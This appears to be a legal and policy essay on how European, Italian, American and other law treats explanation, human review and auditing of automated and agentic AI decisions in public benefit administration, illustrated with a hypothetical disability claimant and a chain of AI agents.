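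Scholars disagree about what the passage prohibits. Janneke Gerards, in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), finds it ambiguous, but says it seems to let police units use machine learning to set the criteria only under very strict conditions. Galetta and Hofmann regard the passage as arguably obiter dictum, a remark not needed to decide the case. They think it rules out only technology that prevents human review because nobody can tell what information the system used, how it processed that information and by what criteria.

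The narrower readings fit the text better, since the Court objected to changes made "without human intervention or review". The prohibition also depends on the word "pre-determined" in one directive, so it does not automatically extend to disability benefits. The point about remedies applies more widely. A claimant challenging a refusal faces the same difficulty as the passenger if nobody can say what caused the refusal, even when the model has not changed since it was deployed.

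### Knowable rules and the right to an explanation

The Italian cases began with a school reform in which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. The algorithm sent some of the highest-ranked teachers far from their home provinces, to teach subjects and levels they had not requested, while teachers with lower scores got posts near home (Monterossi 2019, *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency*).

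The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019 (decision 2270/2019). It treated the algorithm as an administrative act in computerised form. Desantis (2019), in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, writes that the central requirement is that the algorithmic rule be knowable, including who designed the algorithm and how, which data it uses, what priorities it applies, and how it reaches a result. The court held that it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and that this alone invalidated the procedure.

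In December 2019, Italy's Council of State set out three principles in decision 8472/2019: people must be able to know and understand the algorithm, it must not discriminate, and decisions must not be left to it alone. Italy's 2023 code on public contracts has since adopted them. The court's 2019 rulings also welcomed algorithms for standardised procedures involving large numbers of people, which Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* describes as a U-turn from earlier case law.

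The Italian cases come closest to treating a lack of understanding as a legal defect in itself. But they concerned a procedure that somebody had written, so a programmer could in principle explain its rule in ordinary language. Nobody writes the rule in a learned model, and the Council of State has been less clear about what would make such a model knowable. The court could require an interpretable model or accept a description of the training data and the most influential inputs.

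In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what an explanation of an automated decision should contain (C-203/22). An Austrian operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The information she later received did not explain the refusal, because it showed a particularly high credit rating. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna court hearing her case thought she should receive, among other things, her data and the mathematical formula behind the score.

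The Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her only the algorithm would not be enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that a list of every step in the process would not be enough either.

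This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also binds public authorities. The right applies to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. The ruling supports the requirement that reasons be real, because a plausible story about the score would not describe the procedure actually applied. It gives less support to a ban on opaque systems, because an engineer can change one input to an opaque model, run it again and report the new result without understanding how the model produced it.

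Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A person may ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

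If Barker lived in the EU, Article 86 would cover the decision to refuse her, even if a caseworker had approved it. It would not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it. The article also leaves open whether an agency that cannot produce the explanation must stop using the system.

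### One refusal written three times

People who say a system must be understandable may mean any of three things. The affected person needs reasons she can use. The official who reviews the decision needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong. An auditor needs to reconstruct what the whole system did, including what passed between its parts. An explanation of Barker's refusal would be different for each of them.

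The letter to Barker might read:

> We have refused your claim. An automated system gave you 6 points and you needed 8. The main reason is that your file has no recent letter from a specialist. With a letter confirming your diagnosis, you would have scored 9. You can appeal, and you can send other evidence about how your illness affects you.

The note to the caseworker who hears her appeal might read:

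> The points agent treats the lack of a specialist's letter as a sign of mild illness, without checking whether the claimant is waiting for an appointment. Ms Barker has waited fourteen months. The agent's scores are also unreliable for conditions that vary from week to week. Read her GP's notes and award the points yourself.

The record for the auditor might read:

> At 14:02 the coordinating agent (version 4.1) sent 38 documents to the records agent under instruction 17 of the contract. The records agent returned a two-page summary that omitted a physiotherapist's note about falls. The points agent (version 2.3) received only the summary and awarded 6 points. With the note restored, the same version awards 8 points.

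The letter is true and useful, because Barker can follow up with the specialist or ask her GP to write instead. But she would also have won if the records agent had not dropped the physiotherapist's note. The letter omits this because the test behind it changed one input to the points agent and left the earlier steps unchanged.

Now suppose the contractor did not keep the summary and has since replaced the records agent with a newer version. The letter is as accurate as before, so the chain still meets the demand for reasons, but it fails the demand for reconstruction. An auditor cannot discover that the note went missing or check whether thousands of other claimants lost evidence the same way. Running the new version on the old documents would not show what the old version did with them.

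But a complete record would not satisfy the duty to Barker. Four hundred pages of messages between agents would help her no more than the formula would have helped the phone customer.

The organisation that must explain a decision may also lack the information to do so. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, a bank had refused a loan because of SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA claimed that it had made no decision, while the bank did not have the information needed to explain the score. The EU's Court of Justice resolved this by ruling that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Barker's agency could face the same difficulty as the bank, because it owes her the reasons but its contractor holds the records. Its contract would need to oblige the contractor to keep the records and hand them over.

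The European rules distribute their demands unevenly among the three readers:

| Rule | Affected person | Reviewing official | Auditor or court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | Detailed, intelligible account of how the system handled her case | Must not decide an appeal on the algorithm alone | Court may demand the algorithm's characteristics |
| Italian Council of State, 2019 | Must be able to know and understand the rule | Must be able to confirm or reject the result | Court reviews the rule in full |
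| EU Court on air passengers, 2022 | Must understand the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to go to court | Checks each match individually, under clear rules | Police units keep records of all processing; court may examine criteria and programs |
| EU Court on credit scores, 2025 | Which of her data counted, and how | No requirement | Sees allegedly secret information to decide what she may see |
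| Article 86, AI Act | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No requirement in this article | No requirement in this article |

The air-passenger ruling comes closest to requiring that decisions can be reconstructed, because police units must document both the automated assessment and the human review. None of these cases involved a chain of agents. A duty to keep records for such a chain would have to cover the messages between agents and the version of each agent that acted.

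### Trade secrets

Companies object that disclosure would give their product to competitors, and this objection succeeds in some legal systems. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), part of a comparative study of administrative law, reports that Austrian law may deny a party access to source code that would reveal trade secrets, even when the code is already in the court's file.

The 2025 credit ruling requires Dun & Bradstreet to give the information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The authority or court, not the company, then weighs the trade secret against the person's right to an explanation. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The Advocate General in the case thought that such conflicts would be uncommon. In his view, a person is entitled to the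 method, the criteria and their weights, but usually not to the algorithm.

The French Constitutional Council puts the burden on the agency, which may not base decisions on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret. In the December 2019 decision, the Italian Council of State instead placed the burden on the supplier, holding that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

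The French rule seems the most useful to someone like Barker because it makes the agency deal with the company's secrets before it automates anything, while it can still choose another supplier. Weighing interests case by case protects legitimate secrets, but the claimant may have to go to court to find out why she lost.

Secrecy is also a stronger objection to publishing the whole system than to more limited disclosure. Barker's letter reveals almost nothing that a competitor could use, and an auditor, who needs far more information, can examine it in confidence. Neither Barker nor an auditor needs the whole system to be published. Rudin suspects that commercial interest helps explain why opaque models are so common, since a company can charge for a secret formula more easily than for a list of three rules.

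## The view that an official with power to overrule is the right safeguard

Someone has to be able to change the result in Joan Barker's case, because a letter explaining why she lost does not get her the benefit. Most law on automated decisions gives that power to a person. Supporters of this view accept that officials will use software they only partly understand, as long as an official can look at the case, reject the software's answer and substitute her own.

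One reason for this view is that no set of rules anticipates every case. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives small examples. A system flags a payment as possible fraud because a misplaced comma makes it look enormous, when a human reviewer would quickly see the typing error. A system may also draw the wrong conclusion from a blank address field when the person concerned has a protected address.

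A second reason is that someone should answer for the result. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that legal liability exists to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and that software can neither pay compensation nor be deterred. Compensation alone doesn't require reviewers, since the agency could pay Barker without employing any, but a reviewer gives a tribunal a particular person to question about this refusal.

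The third reason is respect for the person affected. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher whose student keeps failing. She talks to him, learns that he is looking after his siblings, and gives him more time. Barker might similarly want a person to listen when she explains that some weeks she cannot get down the stairs, even if the answer were still no.

The AP concedes that people have their own biases and cannot always explain their judgments as precisely as a program can. Supporters therefore need to show that the official will do the job well enough to be relied on.

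### Five rules on human intervention

The table compares two EU laws with rules from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American rule is a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies.

| Rule | Who intervenes | When | Powers | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone acting for the organisation that decides | Before the decision; if an exception allows full automation, afterwards on request | Can change the result | Applies since May 2018 |
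| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it | While a high-risk system is in use | Can disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal official | Before the decision, at the two higher of four impact levels | Makes the final decision | In force since April 2019; revised June 2025 |
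| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone acting for the organisation that decides | Usually afterwards, on request; stricter rules for sensitive data | Can reconsider a decision the person contests | These provisions apply since February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained agency staff | While a high-impact system is in use; on appeal where appropriate | Can intervene in the system's use and review its results | Issued April 2025; agencies had a year to adopt the required practices |

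Only the Canadian directive explicitly requires a person to make the final decision, and only at the higher impact levels. The agency itself answers the questionnaire that sets the level. If it rated the impact of refusing a disability benefit as moderate and reversible, no official would have to decide Barker's claim.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Britain had the same rule until the 2025 Act replaced it with one that lets organisations automate most such decisions if they tell people, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. Both regimes set stricter conditions for health data, which Barker's claim relies on, but a statute that serves a substantial public interest can meet them.

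Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention after an automated decision based on contract or consent. When a law authorises the automation, as is usual for public authorities, the article requires only "suitable measures". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in its 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA that these measures must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision.

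Unlike the other four, Article 14 mainly places a duty on the company that supplies the system, which must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve each ordinary decision.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 but are not yet in force. The EU institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that assesses benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so until December 2027 a benefit agency in the EU must comply with Article 22 but not yet with Article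 14. The GDPR may also change. Member states have agreed a position on amending it, but the European Parliament has yet to agree its own, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation might hope to avoid it by having a person sign off at the end. Levitina adds that an organisation that reads the article narrowly may not tell people that software played a part, which makes a breach almost impossible to detect.

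The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), limits this tactic. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The Court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Second, the decision must come solely from automated processing, which nobody disputed in the case of the score. Third, it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The referring German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

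If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain the score. To close that gap, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when others "draw strongly" on it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied, and the Court left German judges to decide whether one did.

The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly". The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), refers to a "determining role", and the only benchmark in the case is the finding about almost all refusals. An agreement rate alone can't settle the matter. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police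 officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. They may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the recommendations may usually have been right. It would be more informative to know what the officers would have decided before seeing the recommendation.

Suppose a caseworker approves Barker's refusal, and caseworkers at her agency almost always refuse anyone who scores below 8. On the Court's reasoning, the points agent's score of 6 was the decision, so Article 22 would still apply despite the caseworker's approval. The approval also does not return the delegation depth to 0.

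The same reasoning could apply to earlier steps, such as the summary that left out the physiotherapist's note, since it determined the score as surely as the score determined the refusal. But the Court was considering a score that evaluated a person and that one company passed to another. It did not consider an intermediate summary. If every influential step counted as a separate decision, one claim might contain dozens, each with its own right of challenge, and Barker would be no better off.

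It seems more workable to treat the agents as a single automated process and ask whether a person ever examined the claim itself. A caseworker who sees only the summary and the score has examined the agents' account, not the claim itself. The ruling would matter more directly if the agency bought a fraud score from another organisation, because Barker could then demand an explanation from whoever produced it.

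### A test of meaningful intervention

European data protection authorities already say in their guidelines that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The AP's draft turns this into practical questions for organisations. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) covers similar topics and draws on research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Neither document is binding, and the EDPS says that its document offers no legal interpretation. Together, the two documents support a four-part test.

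The reviewer must have the authority to reject the output and be able to use it without suffering for it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. According to the AP, a trainer warned them not to, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Targets can also discourage reviewers from rejecting outputs, so the test should cover them too. The EDPS requires reviewers to have "fitting intentions", meaning that they genuinely try to prevent harm, and attributes part of the Robodebt failure to managers who valued the volume of debt notices over their accuracy.

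An official who can overrule an automated system needs the evidence behind its output, some idea of how the system produced that output, and a way to obtain facts the system never had. The order in which she sees information also matters, because someone who opens a file marked "potential fraudster" tends to read the rest of it with that label in mind.

To assess a reviewer's competence, the AP asks whether she could make the decision without the algorithm and whether she knows when its output is likely to be wrong. If no one person has both kinds of knowledge, the AP suggests a team.

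The AP sets no minimum review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests going through some cases with the reviewers to find out how long a proper review takes.

Three versions of the caseworker in Barker's claim show how the test works. The first approves three hundred refusals in a four-hour afternoon, an average of 48 seconds each.

| | Approves 300 in an afternoon | Has 40 minutes, sees the summary and score | Has 40 minutes and all 38 documents |
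| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | On paper | Yes | Yes |
| Information | Never opens the file | Lacks the physiotherapist's note | Yes |
| Competence | Never uses it | Yes | Yes |
| Time | 48 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The middle column shows the failure that a chain of agents makes more likely. This caseworker is conscientious, well trained and free to disagree, but she still refuses Barker because an earlier agent removed the evidence that would have changed her mind. She would probably pass an inspection of only her training and workload.

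The reviews in the right-hand column are expensive. At forty minutes each, three hundred take 200 hours instead of four, which could cancel much of the saving that justified the system. An agency could review only a sample, but the EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect and does nothing for people outside the sample. The agency could instead send a caseworker only certain types of claim, such as those involving illnesses that come and go. That saves money but depends on predicting where the system will fail.

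An agency can also test its reviewers. The AP suggests counting how often they overrule the system, asking them to decide some cases before they see its answer, and slipping in deliberately wrong outputs to see whether they notice. It warns that monitoring can itself make reviewers less willing to disagree, which is roughly what happened in Poland. (How well reviewers do in such tests is a matter for the experiments.)

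### Why the AI Act names automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of this tendency. It appears to be the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

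The legislative history contains little explanation of why the Act names automation bias. The phrase was in the European Commission's first draft of April 2021, and an opinion from the European Parliament cited experiments in which people trusted AI over their own judgment. Presumably the concern was that if the law relies on a person to decide and she simply follows the machine, the decision is in effect automated. The Act does not mention the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust software even when it is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier see a value judgment in this omission, a sign that legislators worried more about officials who wrongly follow an AI's advice than about officials who wrongly reject it.

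They also explain that the duty will be hard to enforce because it falls on the supplier, while many causes of automation bias lie with the organisation using the system. Barker's agency, for example, decides how many files a caseworker handles in a day, and the supplier can do little about that. Article 26 covers the agency but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles should be read together so that the agency also has a duty, but no court has confirmed this reading.

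The word "aware" is more of a problem because it refers to a state of mind, and a supplier may argue that a warning in the manual is enough to enable it. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the warning has to work. A regulator would then have to show that it hadn't. One mistaken approval would be weak evidence, since people also make mistakes without software. Showing bias normally takes many decisions or an experiment, and repeating an agency's review process under experimental conditions would be slow and expensive.

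A regulator with many decisions to examine still has to know which ones were wrong. Mistakes are easy to identify when a score contains an arithmetical error. But in Barker's case, two experienced caseworkers with the full file might disagree about whether she can work "reliably", and then nobody can be certain that the one who agreed with the software was biased.

For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of review, including time stamps. This would catch the caseworker with 48 seconds per file, but it would be much less useful for detecting one who spends ten minutes on each file and still agrees with the system nearly every time. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies.

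A supplier may also avoid the duty. Article 6 exempts some otherwise high-risk systems if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only support a human assessment, and the supplier itself judges whether a system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn support into a decision. Complying with Article 14 also does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. On their reading of the SCHUFA ruling, a decision can still count as automated if the system's output determines it in practice, even when the official has been warned about bias and has real power to disagree.

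### Are reviewers there to take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In her article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that these people protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

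One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Much of the blame fell on them. Elish argued that people are bad at taking over at the last moment in an emergency, so a design that depends on their doing so is itself flawed.

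A benefit agency faces no such emergency, but responsibility can shift in the same way. If an inquiry found ten thousand wrong refusals, each would be recorded under a caseworker's login. The minister could say that trained staff had approved every one, and the contractor could say that its agents had only made recommendations.

This charge is awkward for defenders because they want a person in the process partly so that someone can answer for the result. Corrêa and colleagues write that oversight makes it easier to allocate liability to particular overseers, which is close to what Elish warns about. The AP also acknowledges the danger in its draft, which reports researchers' warnings that agencies may blame reviewers for harm caused by poor design or by the choice to use an algorithm at all.

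Defenders reply that the reviewer should answer only for what she could control. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how to use personal data must show that it complies with the law, and employing a reviewer does not transfer that duty to her. The AP says that a reviewer should not be punished for honest mistakes, although the organisation may check the quality of her work. The EDPS wants an inquiry into the causes of each failure. If a reviewer misses a warning, investigators should first ask why she had so many to deal with.

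The reply is sound as an account of who ought to be responsible, and the four-part test makes it somewhat more specific. A caseworker who has authority, information, competence and time can fairly be held responsible for her decision, and one who lacks any of these should be able to name whoever withheld it. But none of the five rules expressly protects a reviewer who overrules the system or admits she had no time to check it. Her protection depends mostly on her employer, which may have its own reasons for calling the failure a human error. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, goes further, arguing that requirements for human oversight can lend legitimacy to systems that governments should not use at all.

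## The view that agencies should be judged by evidence and results

An agency can follow every rule on delegation, employ a reviewer with full power to overrule the system, and still refuse Joan Barker when she qualifies. Some people would therefore judge agencies by their decisions, and treat reviewers and design rules as means that may or may not work. Some of them want evidence that a system works before an agency may use it, while others would let agencies automate widely, then audit the outcomes and correct errors.

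### What 41 policies ask of human overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the most detailed case for requiring proof before use. Green surveyed 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about two kinds of American risk score. One kind is used in criminal justice, and the other is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. He found the 41 documents by searching for recent legislation, reading academic and news coverage, and collecting paperwork on the scores. He chose both kinds of score because they were controversial, so his counts do not describe the world's law as a whole.

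Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Twelve of those explicitly let a person request human review afterwards. Another fourteen stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input but don't define it precisely. Broadly, it means that the reviewer can disagree, understands the system and weighs all the relevant information.

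Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do any of this. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on reviewers, but part of his argument doesn't depend on them. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than the job they had before.

He finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS reoffending score as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

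The second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems look safe and shift blame to lower-level staff. Austria's public employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics complained, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators because they chose to put the system into use.

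Green thinks that police facial recognition is unjust even when it is accurate, and that good quality control would only make it harder to oppose, so better reviewers would not answer this objection.

### Proof before use

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a justification for using an algorithm. The agency considers whether the use crosses a red line, meaning it is so objectionable that no degree of accuracy could excuse it. If not, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it has passed rigorous tests on the actual task and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. The tests must be stricter where mistakes do more harm.

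A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone should make the decision. If only one of those conditions holds, people decide by default, and the algorithm may help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

If people and software will share the work, the agency must also show that the people can do their part. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system, and then monitoring after launch.

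In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the system until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

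At Barker's agency, the points sub-agent would do badly under this test. Deciding whether someone with a fluctuating illness can work "reliably" takes a lot of discretion, so caseworkers would make these decisions by default however well the sub-agent scored. The records sub-agent has a better chance because finding a physiotherapist's note takes little discretion. Someone would still have to test whether that sub-agent leaves documents out.

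Governments already require part of this through impact assessments, which are written studies of a system's likely effects, done before an agency uses it. Canada's questionnaire is one example. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, and the American memorandum M-25-21 requires both testing and an impact assessment for high-impact ones. Green complained in 2022 that such rules covered little beyond the algorithm's accuracy and fairness, prohibited few uses outright, and did not require agencies to consider whether a decision was suitable for an algorithm. None required agencies to test people and software together before launch. The newer European and American rules still do not require public approval before a system is used.

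The weakness of Green's scheme is that it tests only the new system, not the officials' existing decisions. Yet he cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. If Barker's caseworkers wrongly refuse one claim in ten and a new system would wrongly refuse one in twenty, more claims are wrongly refused for every month that testing delays the system. Green partly answers this by noting that a government that rejects an algorithm can still change its current practice. But it would be fairer to make the agency measure its officials' mistakes too, since nobody can show that a system improves decisions without knowing how good they were before.

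### Who would do the supervising?

Green's procedure also needs an institution that can examine a system and keep monitoring it. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether existing bodies could do this for AI agents. They interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal).

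The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which could veto a project. Teams consulted these units when something changed, for instance when they started a project, used a new kind of data or moved from a trial to an internal prototype. Once a unit had approved the project, its involvement generally ended. Relations between the teams and the units were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before showing them to compliance staff. Only one official worked in an organisation with a dedicated AI body that had formal authority.

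This arrangement suits software that stays the same between approvals. An agent can produce a new event worth checking every few minutes, so consulting a separate unit each time would be unworkable. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the supervision has to move to the departments that use the agents, with some central oversight remaining. Their interviewees reported that staff in those departments were short of time and digital skills and saw extra oversight duties as a burden.

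Six people are too few to generalise from, and they all came through an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated. If anything, officials who sign up for such a course probably work in agencies that take AI more seriously than most. The finding is a problem for both views, because a single approval before launch would not cover what an agent does afterwards, and auditing outcomes requires auditors who know how to audit agents. Schmitz and colleagues found no well-established framework for auditing agents.

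### Automate widely and audit the outcomes

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) takes the second position. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, was Estonia's chief information officer. The paper argues that governments are failing to deliver public services and that most of their procedures are part of the problem. It proposes giving teams of agents a measurable goal and letting them work out the steps. One agent might have to approve 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another might process routine benefit claims with over 97 per cent accuracy and explain each decision in plain language.

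Civil servants would then handle exceptions, oversee high-value decisions and set the goals. The white paper asks when human review becomes "an unnecessary overhead", and whether an agency that insists on it should have to justify it. Such a requirement would reverse Green's burden of proof. The white paper also asks whether people who want a human decision should accept a longer wait or some cost.

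Ilves and colleagues do propose safeguards. Every agent would have a person or institution legally responsible for it, and every decision would leave a record of the agent's reasoning steps. People could contest high-risk decisions or have a human override them. Agencies would regularly publish measures of error rates, fairness and service quality after launch as well as at launch. Everyone could then see if a system kept failing, which most agencies do not now make possible for decisions by officials.

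The white paper was a first version meant to start a discussion, and it expressly left AI safety, ethics and regulation for later. ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* reports that a fuller edition followed in October 2025, with more than 20 contributors and twelve functions of government instead of ten. The first version's figures for permits and benefits are invented targets that no agency had achieved, and the paper describes no trial of an agent deciding benefit claims.

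### The Emirates' two-year target

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan of this kind. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". In its own account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government promises lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. Ministries will join in phases, with performance and impact continuously assessed before each wider rollout.

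Sheikh Mohammed said the government will judge ministers and directors general over the two years on their ability to adopt the change, their speed, and their mastery of AI tools. He did not mention how many decisions their agents get right. On those criteria, a minister who delays a system because it wrongly refuses claims would look worse than one who launches it. The plan therefore differs from the outcome auditing that Ilves and colleagues propose, unless the impact assessments can stop a launch.

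The project's progress so far provides little evidence about autonomous decisions. In mid-May the team was still identifying the requirements and mechanisms it would need, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. A week later the government launched its first agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. As described in The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), these agents mostly help staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employees who answer the public. The cabinet also announced training for 80,000 government workers.

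In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on strategy and policy (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). The UAE cabinet has since approved a national strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents. The first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). None of these reports includes an error rate or the share of services that agents now run.

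Outside observers doubt the timetable more than the aim. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC says the UAE has the computing power, but redesigning workflows and policies will take years. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, thinks the 50 per cent target is achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. He expects trust and accountability problems to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* also names accountability, transparency, data security and human oversight as the main risks.

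Roushdy's "if" matters because the April announcement does not define what counts as a converted service. If an agent that looks up information for a clerk counts, the government could reach half without any agent making a decision. The figure would then show how many offices use agents, but not whether services had improved.

### Would American law allow it?

The Emirates can reorganise by decree, but an American agency has to expect lawsuits. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing American administrative law can accommodate machine learning, even for some decisions made without review by an official.

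They began with the rule that Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. A machine-learning system needs a goal written in mathematical terms, so officials must state what they want more exactly than most statutes do. Courts have been especially suspicious of giving public power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no business interests of its own.

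The leading due process case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without first having a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld that procedure after weighing Eldridge's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Coglianese and Lehr observed that a system that makes fewer mistakes does well under this test.

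On transparency, they argued that an agency can justify an algorithm by explaining its purpose, its design and the tests that show it works. American courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions and would rarely need to know how the algorithm weighed each input.

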